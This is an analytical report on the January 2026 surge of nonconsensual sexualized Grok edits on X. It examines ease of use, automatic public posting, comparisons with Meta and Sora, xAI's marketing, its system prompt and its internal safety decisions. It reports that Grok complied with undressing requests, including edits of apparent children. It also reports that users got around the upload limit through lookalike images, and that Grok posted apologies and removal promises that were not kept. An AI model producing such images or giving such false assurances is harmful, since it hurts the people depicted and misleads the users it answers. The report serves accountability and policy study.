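xAI had put an obstacle in roughly the right place five months earlier. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025) reported that, when tested on 11 August, the standalone image generator did not offer its sexual setting for real photos that users uploaded. The safeguard was leaky, since users could still generate a picture resembling a real person and turn that into a nude video. The age check was weaker still. On phones it asked for a year of birth, with 2000 already selected.

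In January 2026 Winters (2026), the federation's director of AI and privacy, returned to this point in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*. Winters wrote that the August app "included friction for using real photos", whereas Grok's account on X would now make such images "on command in a public feed".

Winters compared the app in August with X in January, and the app had changed in between. In the Reuters test in mid-January, the Grok chatbot sexualized most of the photos that reporters uploaded. The City of Baltimore alleges that the app could produce more explicit pictures than the @Grok account. The August limit also applied to a setting for nudity, while most of the January pictures on X did not show nudity. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the app was safer in January, but it does show that xAI knew how to treat photos of real people differently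 from other pictures and released a tool on X that failed to do so effectively.

### Whether it was really one click

The AGs' phrase is literally wrong. The edit button took a click, a typed request and a short wait, and tagging @Grok took an ordinary reply and no special button. 80 Level also wrote that X had reduced the process to "clicking a single dedicated button", but the menu it then described had a tab for the user's instructions. Anthony Brown came closer with "the push of a few buttons" in the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026).

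The phrase "one-click image editing" fits nudify sites better than Grok, because a visitor can upload a photo and click without typing anything. One site that Gibson and colleagues studied advertised results "with the click of a button."

"One-click" is an exaggeration, but it does little damage to the attorneys general's argument because typing a few words is hardly an obstacle. However, the phrase leaves out the typed request, which gave xAI an obvious opportunity to have Grok refuse, since Grok received the written instruction with the photo before it made anything.

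### Ease and permissiveness

A refusal is also a form of friction, but it helps to separate ease of access from permissiveness. Ease is how little effort it takes to reach a tool and send it a request, and permissiveness is how readily the tool complies. Roughly, the number of harmful images equals the number of harmful requests multiplied by the share that the tool grants. Ease mainly raises the number of requests. If the tool grants almost none of them, even a very large number does little harm.

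The Reuters test separates ease of use from permissiveness fairly well. Uploading a photo and typing a request takes about as much effort in ChatGPT or Gemini as in the Grok chatbot, so the difference in results came from permissiveness. WIRED's examples of bikini deepfakes from ChatGPT and Gemini are an intermediate case. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that people can use rival generators and Photoshop for the same purpose, but with "greater effort".

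Some earlier sources were also permissive but hard to use. Before nudify sites, someone who wanted a sexual deepfake needed technical skill or had to commission one. Sellers on the Mr. Deepfakes forum charged an average of $87.50 for a video, which Gibson and colleagues contrast with an average of $0.64 for an image on nudify sites. Comparing videos with still images exaggerates the fall in price, but the skill and cost must have put off many people.

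Grok on X was both easy to use and permissive. Ease of use is a weaker complaint on its own than the AGs' numbering suggests, because they would have had little to object to if the model behind the edit button had reliably refused harmful requests. But because Grok was so permissive, each step xAI removed made matters worse.

The distinction also affects the remedy. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* separates an AI model from the interfaces people use to reach it, and points out that limiting one interface leaves the others open. Adding friction to the @Grok account would not have made the Grok app stricter, but a better refusal filter could have covered every route.

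### The objection that good products remove friction

Musk promoted the edit button with a video in which a user added two children to a photo of a couple. Making that kind of edit easy seems harmless. Google Photos has offered a similar feature since September 2025, in which users type the changes they want and Gemini makes them. Ease of use is not a fault in itself, since designers in every industry try to remove steps and most good software is easy to use.

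The usual reply is that a company can keep most edits easy and make only the risky ones harder. The August limit on uploaded photos attempted this, as does the AGs' demand that X users be able to stop Grok from editing their pictures. People could still save a photo and upload it elsewhere, but an opt-out would bring back two of the steps that X had removed. X later moved some way in this direction. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* describes a Grok-powered tool from April 2026 that appears in the window where users compose their own posts and can also blur parts of a picture. A user can presumably still load someone else's photo into it, but the tool no longer appears on every stranger's picture.

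Data from Fontana and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a more targeted check would inconvenience other users. Of the roughly 50,000 image conversations they analyzed, their AI model flagged 2,643, and human review found that about 1,100 of those were false alarms. If X had used the same model to hold images back before posting, it would have stopped about 5% of the total, including the roughly 2% that were false alarms. In a smaller sample that the researchers labeled by hand, the model missed very few real cases.

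That seems a small drawback, although the real one would be larger because users would adapt to the check and the researchers sometimes disagreed about what counted as intimate. Many requests also look harmless in isolation. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, the request that had defined the January trend, and three-quarters combined two or more kinds of change. A filter that looks for a few sexual words would miss many of these cases. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the original photo, the request and the finished image together before anything appears in public.

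### Evidence on small obstacles

The direct way to test the AGs' assumption would be to add a step for some users and compare how many abusive images they and other users make. No published study appears to have done this. Existing research is about larger obstacles, and its results are mixed.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three forums around the time the Take It Down Act passed and Mr. Deepfakes closed. According to Fontana and colleagues, it found that the new law did not suppress activity on those forums. Similarly, Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models of real people in 2025, but the news site 404 Media found that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) was slightly more encouraging, concluding that explicit bans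 on deepfake pornography in EU countries appear to have "a mild deterrence effect".

The forum and Civitai results come from people who had already joined a deepfake community or made the effort to collect models, so one more obstacle was unlikely to stop them. The AGs' argument depends more on casual users. Gibson and colleagues believe that nudify sites have "erased the friction that once may have stopped the initial casual curiosity". This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

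Fontana and colleagues traced the cases they confirmed on X after the January restrictions to 839 users. About a fifth of these users were responsible for 56% of the cases, and nine people for 20%. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the new obstacles had deterred casual users but not persistent ones. However, the researchers have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so abuse may have been just as concentrated then. Requiring payment was no obstacle to people who already paid, and Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and was a target of the images, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

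The timing of the surge also suggests that ease of editing alone doesn't explain it. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reports that by April 2025, users of X's mobile app could already edit other people's pictures by pressing and holding the image. Even after the web button arrived, use stayed fairly low for several days. The City of Baltimore cites only about 300,000 Grok images in the nine days before Musk's bikini post of 31 December. xAI improved its image tools during 2025, so the April version may have been less tempting. Still, editing had been easy for months, and the surge came only after Musk had joined in and requests and results were filling public threads.

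## Automatic public posting on X

According to Kelley Drye's summary of the letter, the attorneys general objected to both the production and the "public dissemination" of Grok's images. Most AI companies produce images without publishing them. ChatGPT or Gemini returns a picture to the person who asked for it, and that person decides whether to share it. When someone tagged @Grok on X, xAI's own account published the picture.

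### From a tag to a public reply

Maddie, a 23-year-old student, had posted a photo on X of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. On New Year's Day 2026, she found that a stranger had asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini. A second stranger had then asked it to replace the bikini with dental floss. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the images for an article that The Star reprinted.

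In a case like this, the user finds the photo, tags @Grok and types an instruction. xAI's system then generates a new picture and posts it as a reply in the same thread, so, as Fontana and colleagues write, "generation is itself a public post." The user doesn't see the picture before it becomes public. xAI's staff can't have checked every picture either, since the account was posting nearly 500,000 images a day in early January.

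Generating a picture means making it, and publishing it means putting it where other people can see it. Hosting means storing the file and delivering it to anyone who opens the page, and amplifying means bringing the picture to people who would not otherwise have come across it. With an ordinary chatbot, the AI company generates the picture, the user publishes it (if anyone does), and usually some other company hosts it. When a user tagged Grok on X, xAI and its subsidiary generated, published and hosted the picture. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, made this complaint when he sued in November 2026, accusing SpaceX of allowing Grok and X to "create, host, and share" dangerous content (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable*).

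xAI could reply that users chose publicity. Anyone who tags @Grok in a thread can see that it answers in public, and X also had a separate Grok tab for people who did not want an audience. That is a fair point about the users' intentions, and it makes them responsible too. But xAI had decided that a tag would lead to a public post, and it did not give the user a preview or the person in the photo a say.

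xAI also kept control of the result. On X, only the holder of an account or X itself can delete that account's posts. A user who regretted a request could delete the request, but Grok's reply belonged to @Grok. Who published the picture also bears on whether Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, covers such replies.

The complaint about automatic posting applies only to tags, because the edit button left it to the user to publish the result.

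### The media tab and reposts

Images from Grok's replies also appeared in the @Grok account's "Media" tab, which the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) described as a gallery of every image the AI generated. Visitors could scroll through edited images of strangers without knowing the threads they came from. xAI had disabled the tab by 2 January, but the pictures stayed in the replies, as Oneindia's *Grok Under Fire* also reported.

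The gallery can't have been essential to the surge, since Grok kept posting huge numbers of images for about a week after xAI closed the gallery. The threads probably mattered more, because anyone reading an ordinary conversation could see the request and the result together and repost the picture to their own followers.

There is much less evidence about how widely the images spread than about how many were posted. Virginia and Oregon allege that posts on X circulated them to millions of people, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The three January counts measured images posted, not views. Many replies on X reach only a handful of readers, while a few reach a very large number, so 3 million sexualized images could have received anywhere from a moderate to an enormous number of views. X has the viewing figures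 that could resolve this uncertainty.

### A different design was available

Public replies can be useful. Fontana and colleagues cite research by Mei and colleagues showing that people mostly use the public Grok account to look things up, check facts and take part in debates. If Grok gets a fact wrong in a thread, other readers can correct it.

That reason is much weaker for automatically posting edited photos of people, and xAI could have treated images differently from text. Only about 2.5% of the public conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected in February and March 2026 included an image made by Grok. xAI could have sent those images privately to the person who asked, without changing the rest. The share with images was probably higher in early January, before xAI limited image replies to paying users, but sending them privately would still not have affected text replies.

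Grok had already done something similar on occasion. In May 2025, when users asked it to "remove her clothes", it usually posted the edited picture in the thread. Sometimes it posted only a link to a separate chat containing the image, Newcombe reported in Gizmodo. The link was still public, but the picture did not appear directly under the woman's own photo.

### What publication did to the people in the pictures

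A woman targeted on X was likely to find out quickly, because the picture appeared in the replies to her own post, whereas a woman whose coworker uses a nudify app on her photo may never find out. Conger and colleagues quoted a 5 January post in which one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a sexualized image of herself. Maddie told Bloomberg that she felt "hopeless, helpless and just disgusted".

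Because the target would see the picture, users could make one to hurt her. An influencer known as BBJess told Bloomberg that websites had finally begun to take down older fakes of her when Grok started a flood of new ones, and that the posts got worse after she criticized the deepfakes on X. Deepfake Watch, a newsletter from the fact-checking organization BOOM, describes an Indian woman it calls "Nisha". After she criticized the trend in a post, someone took her display picture, the only photo she had uploaded, and asked Grok to put her in a bikini. In a passage quoted by the D.C. Attorney General, the attorneys general wrote that people were using Grok's images to "harass public figures and ordinary social media users alike". These cases support that claim, but we can't tell from a few accounts gathered by journalists how often users were retaliating.

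A fake posted as a reply under a woman's own post also reaches the people who read her posts, who may include friends, relatives and employers, while one on a deepfake forum mainly reaches people who went looking for fakes. Maddie asked for anonymity because she was worried about her job prospects. Mikomi, a costume performer who also posts erotica, could not simply leave X because her work depends on it. She had posted a notice that she did not consent to edits and had tried blocking Grok, but told Bloomberg that "nothing works".

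People did not have to be famous to be targeted. In the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, about 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Their AI model classified 23% of all the targets as private individuals, but that figure is uncertain because the model agreed with human annotators about people's public roles only 52% of the time. The researchers think the figure is more likely too low than too high, because some people the model put in other categories may also have been private individuals.

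Public threads also made the abuse easy to copy, because anyone could read the request and see that it had worked. In Maddie's case, the second stranger started from what the first had made. Nobody has measured how many users learned to do this from public threads.

Finally, public posting exposed the images to people who had not asked for them and did not appear in them. The City of Baltimore alleges in its consumer protection case that residents encountered nonconsensual sexual images and sexual images of children simply by using a mainstream social network. Some of the images were upsetting in other ways. Indicator reported that Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis that week.

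The harm these pictures do to most targets is hard to measure. Fontana and colleagues cite McGlynn and colleagues' interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse in general, which found isolation and broken relationships as well as immediate distress. That study predates Grok, and a bikini edit will often do less damage than a leaked sex video. But damage to relationships plausibly depends on who sees an image, and @Grok put the edited images in front of the target's own readers.

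### Pictures that stayed up

X responded poorly to reports in the cases that journalists documented. Maddie and her friends reported the edited images but never got an answer, and the images were still up when Bloomberg published its article. X told Nisha that the image she reported did not break the rules. Some targets argued with Grok in the replies. It often replied with an apology and a promise to remove the picture, which looked like an official response, but in many cases the picture stayed up.

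A 2024 audit suggests that X had the technical means to remove nonconsensual nude images quickly. In the audit, which Fontana and colleagues describe, Qiwei and colleagues reported nude images to X through two channels. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright violations, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as nonconsensual nudity.

Of the 101 sexualized images of apparent children in the CCDH's sample from 29 December to 8 January, 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine. One was an edit of a girl's "before-school selfie" that put her in a bikini. Engadget reported that images could remain available at their direct web addresses even after the posts containing them were gone.

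The Record wrote that almost 30% of the images remained available a week or more "after they were flagged", which implies that somebody had reported them to X. The CCDH's dates show only that 7 to 17 days had passed since Grok posted them. The 29% figure therefore does not show whether X left up images after they were reported, which would be worse than failing to find them.

The sample is also small. With 29 of 101 still public, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 20% to 38%. The other 72 had disappeared, perhaps because X was removing them. But if the sample was representative, several thousand sexualized images of apparent children were still public a week after the surge, while the @Grok account was drawing international attention. X did not need user reports to find these images, because its parent company's software had generated them all.

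Anyone could save a picture while it was public and post it elsewhere, so even complete removal from X would not have deleted those copies. A private image can spread this way only after someone leaks it.

### Meta and Sora

The attorneys general told xAI that it was "unique among the major AI labs" in connecting its tools directly to a social network with hundreds of millions of users. Taken literally, that is wrong, because by January 2026 Meta had for some time offered image generation inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which have billions of users.

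Like xAI, Meta had a bot that generated images and posted them where other people could see them. In a group chat, a member could tag Meta AI and ask for a picture, which then appeared for everyone in the chat. Meta AI also posted text replies in Facebook groups. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that the bot would reply when a member tagged it or when a question had gone unanswered for an hour, and that it had told a group of New York parents that it had a child in the city's schools.

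In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's apps also had chatbots that produced sexual images. These bots impersonated celebrities and, when users asked, returned photorealistic pictures of those celebrities in lingerie. But users got the pictures in a chat with the bot, and Meta had no official account that took a photo from a stranger's public post, undressed the person in it and posted the result as a reply.

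OpenAI's Sora app is in some ways the harder case, because OpenAI built it around sharing. The app launched in September 2025 and generated short videos, which people could watch and remix in a public feed. It was far smaller than X, so it falls outside the letter's "hundreds of millions of users", but size is a poor reason to ignore it, because a video posted on a small network can still humiliate someone in front of everyone they know.

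Sora differed in how it handled consent. To let the app use their likeness, users recorded a short video of themselves, which OpenAI called a cameo. They then chose who could use it: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see the videos others had made with it, including unpublished drafts, and could delete those videos or withdraw permission. At launch, the app also blocked uploads of photos of real people. Users saw the videos they made before choosing whether to post them.

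These controls could not protect the dead, and in October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones. People who let everyone use their likeness sometimes regretted it. Videos also spread to other networks, where withdrawing permission in Sora does little. Indicator describes a Sora clip of a fake British member of Parliament that went viral in January.

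Still, a company could combine AI generation with a social feed and ask people first, as OpenAI had done with Sora three months before the surge on X. Sora left people's likenesses out until they opted in. The attorneys general were asking xAI for less than that, since they wanted users to be able to opt out of edits by @Grok.

The letter's "unique among the major AI labs" claim is true in a narrower form. Among the major AI companies, only xAI ran an account on a large public network that, by default, published edits of strangers' photos in reply to those strangers. The narrower claim describes the problem better. xAI could have fixed this part of the problem without separating Grok from X, by changing what happened after a user tagged Grok.

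### Whether publicity did some good

Because @Grok posted in public, however, people noticed the abuse within days and could measure it. Copyleaks made its early estimate by looking through the account's public photo tab, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*. All the later counts also relied on public posts. Governments acted within about two weeks, though nudify sites had operated for years with much less attention.

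Private tools conceal both their users and their victims. Baltimore's complaint quotes a 2024 study by Umbach and colleagues, which observed that people targeted on dedicated sites or in closed communities "may not know about or find out about their images". The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that in January 2026 analysts found dark web users sharing topless pictures of girls that the users said they had made with Grok. These pictures seemed more extreme than what people had been reporting on X. If regulators punish only the abuse they can see, they give companies a reason to move the same abuse where regulators can't see it.

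Conger and colleagues found that after X announced its block on 14 January, the @Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website went on making sexual images in private, so the public feed made xAI's progress look greater than it was.

None of this is a strong defense of public posting, because the transparency depended on exposing the women in the pictures, who had not agreed to it. Public posting also did not replace the private abuse, because Grok allowed both.

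xAI was not offering transparency anyway. Fontana and colleagues applied to X in late 2025 for data on Grok under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a way to request a platform's public data, and X declined. They then collected conversations through ten accounts created for the purpose, which they concede probably broke X's rules. Closing the media tab, too, made the images harder to find while leaving them up.

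A company can let outsiders check what its image generator makes without showing images of victims publicly. It can keep logs, let independent auditors test its safeguards and publish figures on refusals and reports. If X had delivered @Grok's image replies privately without taking any of these steps, fewer women would have found a stranger's edit under their own photos, but researchers would have lost their main way of checking whether Grok was still making such edits.

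## Marketing and the claim of "a feature, not a bug"

Automatic posting explains how Grok's images reached the public, and the attorneys general suggested that Grok produced them so readily because xAI had built it to. In the passage of their letter that CNHI reproduces, they wrote that xAI had "purposefully developed its text models to engage in explicit exchanges", had given its image models a "spicy mode", and had repeatedly used these capabilities as selling points. They concluded that the ability to create NCII "appeared to be a feature, not a bug", a phrase programmers use for intended behavior that looks like a mistake.

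### Three meanings of "by design"

The AGs also wrote that Grok seemed to be encouraging the abuse "by design". That could mean any of three things:

- xAI wanted people to make NCII with Grok.
- xAI knew that people were making NCII with Grok and accepted it.
- xAI made Grok permissive for other reasons, such as attracting users, and NCII was a by-product.

More than one of these could be true. A company might allow sexual content to attract users, find out that some of them were making undressed images of strangers, and continue to allow it.

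The attorneys general called the ability to make nonconsensual intimate images a feature only in the last sentence of the passage. "A feature, not a bug" implies that xAI wanted these images, but the attorneys general did not claim that in the reasons they gave. They complained that xAI used explicit chat and spicy mode as selling points, and did not accuse it of advertising nonconsensual images. They described those images as a by-product of spicy mode, writing that its explicit output ended up sexualizing people who had not agreed to it.

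The attorneys general hedged this claim with "appeared", reasonably, since they were relying largely on published reports. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General kept the hedge in its press release, but Kelley Drye's lawyers dropped it, writing that the AGs "explained that xAI designed certain chat behavior" as a feature. PhillyVoice's *Pa., N.J. attorneys general join push to halt nonconsensual sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the AGs accused xAI of promoting Grok's capacity to create pornography. That is closer to the AGs' reasons, though pornography can be lawful.

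Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, made a different claim, without the hedge, when the state sued in November 2026. He wrote that for Musk's companies, "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", as quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). That claim is easier to prove, because a company can choose weak safeguards to save money or please its users without wanting everything that gets past them.

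### How xAI sold explicit content

xAI advertised Grok as permissive from the start. Virginia's lawsuit notes that it promised a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In 2023 "spicy" probably meant controversial. By the summer of 2025 it meant sexual.

The AGs were right about the text models. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* describes a flirtatious female avatar that could strip on command and a chatbot with "sexy" and "unhinged" modes. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quotes instructions telling Ani, an anime-style companion, to be "always a little horny" and to demand the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Instructions for other companions aimed to keep people in the conversation for as long as possible.

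But Ani is a fictional character, so an explicit chat with it does not sexualize a real person. At most, Ani supports the by-product reading, since a company that sells erotic chat has a commercial reason to loosen its filters on sexual content in general.

Spicy mode is more relevant because it produced realistic pictures of people. "Spicy" was one of four options for turning a Grok Imagine image into a video. Mati Roy, an xAI employee, posted that the mode "can do nudity" and later deleted the post, according to the Consumer Federation of America. xAI released Grok Imagine to paying users on 4 August 2025 and made it free for everyone three days later. Musk also promoted the mode that month, posting that spicy mode had helped earlier technologies, such as VHS, to succeed, according to Gold's CNN article *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. He presumably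 meant that pornography had helped sell video recorders and could do the same for AI.

None of this advertised fakes of real people, and xAI had put some limits on those. According to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025), the generator allowed content showing celebrities but seemed to have extra restrictions for real people, such as refusing to show a pregnant Donald Trump. xAI also did not offer the spicy option for uploaded photos in August. It would have had little reason to set these limits if it had wanted users to make NCII.

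However, they did not work well. The Verge's journalist got the topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first attempt, without asking for nudity. She had chosen the celebrity, but the nudity came from xAI's setting. This is good evidence that the nudity was a by-product, though xAI almost certainly knew about the problem once The Verge had published the story.

Spicy mode was less closely connected to the January images than the AGs implied. Users on X did not have to choose a mode, and many of the results were bikini pictures rather than nudes. Spicy mode is therefore better evidence of xAI's attitude to sexual content than of how people made most of the public images.

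The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) describes the marketing in nearly the opposite way, arguing that Musk's companies presented Grok as a responsible, general-purpose assistant and hid how weak its safeguards were. Both accounts could be correct if xAI promised nudity and also promised that real people were safe from it. But one of the city's main examples is doubtful. The complaint quotes a page stating that Spicy Mode "does not support uploading photos of real people" and attributes it to the companies, but the website it cites does not appear to be xAI's.

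### The system prompt

xAI published some of Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Virginia alleges that in these prompts xAI told Grok to "assume good intent", stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage, and put minimal restrictions on sexual content.

The statement about age is literally true, since 18- and 19-year-olds are teenagers and many adults call women girls. In the published instructions it appears alongside a reminder that AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent, so xAI seems to have been trying to reduce needless refusals of all kinds. The instructions also allowed fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. This fits the by-product reading, and none of the quoted lines is an instruction to make sexual images of real people.

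But some mistakes about age are more serious than others. Grok annoys a writer if it refuses a story because it mistook an adult character for a child, but it may produce CSAM if it mistakes a child in a photo for an adult. Someone at xAI considered words that leave a person's age unclear and told the model not to assume they meant a minor. That is some evidence that the company accepted a risk, although it doesn't show that anyone there knew of actual images when they wrote the line.

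The prompt's instruction to assume good intent also doesn't explain the results of the Reuters test, since the reporters had often stated their bad intent. It is unclear how much instructions for a chatbot controlled the image model. xAI could have kept the same prompt and still checked every finished picture before releasing it.

### Musk's posts and the surge

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and commented "Perfect". He also shared a picture of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*, he added the comment "Kind hot ngl" (not gonna lie). Gold reported that Musk also reposted bikini pictures of other people, including Bill Gates.

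The City of Baltimore argues that the bikini post "operated as marketing and promotion" for image editing, because Musk was the public face of both X and xAI. That seems a fair description of the post's effect, but the post is weak evidence that xAI wanted nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), because Musk had agreed to the picture of himself and the other subject was a rocket.

The Gates picture is more awkward for xAI. Nothing suggests that Gates agreed to it, so by the AGs' broad definition the head of the company shared NCII. This is the closest the public evidence comes to showing that xAI's leadership welcomed such images. Still, mocking a famous rival is very different from wanting strangers to use Grok to undress a student. The repost is better evidence of acceptance, because it shows that Musk had seen people using Grok this way and treated it as a joke.

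The figures usually cited for the effect of Musk's posts come from Conger and colleagues. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, an increase from about 35,000 to about 490,000 a day. The comparison can't show how much of that increase the posts caused.

Both totals include every kind of image, and people were also using Grok much more for other purposes. Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* describes another trend from around the same time, in which users posted photos of Donald Trump with someone else and asked Grok to "remove the pedophile", and Grok removed Trump. Subtracting the Times's 1.8 million sexualized images of women from the later total leaves 2.6 million, more than eight times the number of all images in the earlier period. The Times estimate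 was conservative, but even if 65% of the images were sexualized, as the CCDH found, about 1.5 million others would remain, or five times the earlier total.

Users had also begun asking Grok for bikini pictures before Musk's posts. According to Gold, Copyleaks found that the trend may have started with adult-content creators who asked for sexualized pictures of themselves as advertising, and that other users almost immediately requested similar pictures of women who had not consented.

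A rough calculation suggests that total use was already rising. The CCDH put Grok's output from 29 December to 8 January at 4.6 million images, while the Times put it at 4.4 million from 31 December. The difference of 200,000 implies 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, nearly three times the average for the nine days before the posts. But the totals come from separate analyses, and rounding alone could account for much of the difference.

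Other changes after 31 December could each have brought in users who never saw Musk's posts. It was New Year, public threads were showing more and more people what Grok would do, and within days news coverage was describing the requests in detail. X could estimate the effect of Musk's posts much better by comparing people who saw them with similar people who did not, or by checking whether requests jumped within an hour of the posts. It has published neither analysis.

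Musk had tens of millions of followers, so his posts probably contributed a good deal to the surge. But the City of Baltimore overstates the case when it attributes 3 million sexualized images to the "eleven days after Musk's post", because the CCDH's eleven-day period began two days before the post. Even if the posts had caused the whole surge, they would show how Musk promoted the feature after its release, not why xAI had built it.

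### Decisions inside xAI

The best evidence of xAI's intentions comes from former employees. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained internal documents and interviewed more than half a dozen people who had worked at X or xAI. They reported that in spring 2025 xAI asked staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and other disturbing content. The company had previously told people on several teams to skip such material so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By summer it had changed this policy, and one person who worked with the image generator was told that labeling AI-made nudes was fine.

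The reported motive was growth. Grok was dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps, and Musk was championing "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. This again supports the by-product reading.

Some of the same reporting supports the claim that xAI knew. The person who worked with the image generator said requests to "undress" someone had been frequent since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In June, a public post on X about Grok's edits of real women got more than 27 million views.

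The 90% is one anonymous person's estimate, and we don't know whether it reached anyone senior. The warnings are harder for xAI to explain away, since they went to management in meetings and messages. But other details suggest neglect more than a plan. Safety staff at X struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact, and xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

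xAI may also have neglected safeguards deliberately. Gold reported that at a meeting in the weeks before the surge, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. Gold did not report which restrictions he disliked, and they may have had nothing to do with real people. Around then, three members of the safety team, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. A former employee quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* claimed that Musk wanted the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. If that is right, xAI's leadership knew that fewer safeguards would lead to more abuse of some kind and accepted it.

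Most of these witnesses were anonymous, and many had left the companies, perhaps unhappily. Ashley St. Clair told the Post that Musk used to message engineers asking them to make Grok more "based" (roughly, less politically correct), but she was in a custody dispute with him. Even so, CNN and the Post both found that the safety team was very small and that leadership wanted fewer limits on sexual content. Neither got an answer from xAI, apart from an automatic email to CNN that read "Legacy Media Lies."

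The surge was also good for business. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to figures that Siddiqui and colleagues obtained from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. Musk boasted that Grok was reaching first place in one country's app store after another. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. This growth gave xAI a reason not to act quickly, though it doesn't prove that the company planned the scandal. Musk's and Bier's posts also show that they were following usage closely during the week when anyone could still get image replies from @Grok for free.

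### xAI's side

xAI can point out that it had banned much of this. Its acceptable use policy, in force since January 2025, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualizing children. X's rules allowed adult nudity only if people had made and shared it with consent. These rules count somewhat against the idea that xAI wanted NCII, though not heavily, since a written ban costs almost nothing.

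xAI's ban on abusive images is a poor answer to the charge that the company knew of the abuse and accepted it. The ban shows that xAI had recognized the danger, and its own software then produced what users were forbidden to make. The ban is also consistent with the view that the abuse was a by-product, because a company that prohibits something in its rules while loosening its filters should expect some of it anyway.

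The policy's wording also left a gap. A picture of a woman in a bikini is not obviously "pornographic", so the rule may not have covered many of the images in the January trend. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) sets out the company's current, broader rule, which prohibits AI-made content that shows an identifiable person in an "intimate or sexual context" without consent. But that page dates from May 2026, when the Take It Down Act's removal duty became enforceable, so it doesn't show what xAI intended in January.

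In early January the @Grok account also called the sexualized pictures of children "isolated cases" and blamed "lapses in safeguards". If that was true, xAI had neither wanted nor accepted these images. But The Nation (2026) describes the post about lapses as "auto-generated", and the post about isolated cases ended with its own character count, "(214 chars)", which suggests that a person didn't write it. Posts that a chatbot probably wrote are weak evidence of what xAI knew, whether xAI cites them as an excuse or Baltimore cites them as an admission.

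More useful evidence comes from an xAI employee's reply to a user who complained on 1 January that the editing feature did not properly exclude children. The employee said the team was "looking into further tightening" its guardrails, according to Gold. This suggests that at least some people at xAI saw the images as a fault to fix. It also means the company knew about the problem at least a week before it restricted image replies to subscribers. Both the reply and @Grok's posts were about children, and neither described the undressing of adult women as a lapse.

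Musk also offered the explanation that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes produce something unexpected. That may have happened in some cases, but AI Forensics had found that simple, direct requests were enough.

xAI's best argument is that allowing adult fiction is different from allowing fakes of real people. Musk said that in the United States, with adult settings turned on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film. That is a real distinction, and the AGs blurred it when they moved from explicit chat and spicy mode to NCII. It largely defeats the inference that a company selling erotica must want nonconsensual images. It does much less against the other two readings, because Grok did not keep to the distinction in practice.

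Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a system can check whether a picture shows children and then behave more cautiously, but that such checks slow responses, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company that doesn't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" ends up with "more gray areas".

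Edited photos were one of the easier places to draw such a line, because a photo of a person usually shows someone real. When a user asks for a nude woman in words alone, the system has to work out whether the result resembles anybody. xAI could have kept spicy mode for invented adults and refused all sexual edits of photos. Adult-content creators would then have needed another tool to make such edits to pictures of themselves.

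## Whether the misuse was "entirely predictable"

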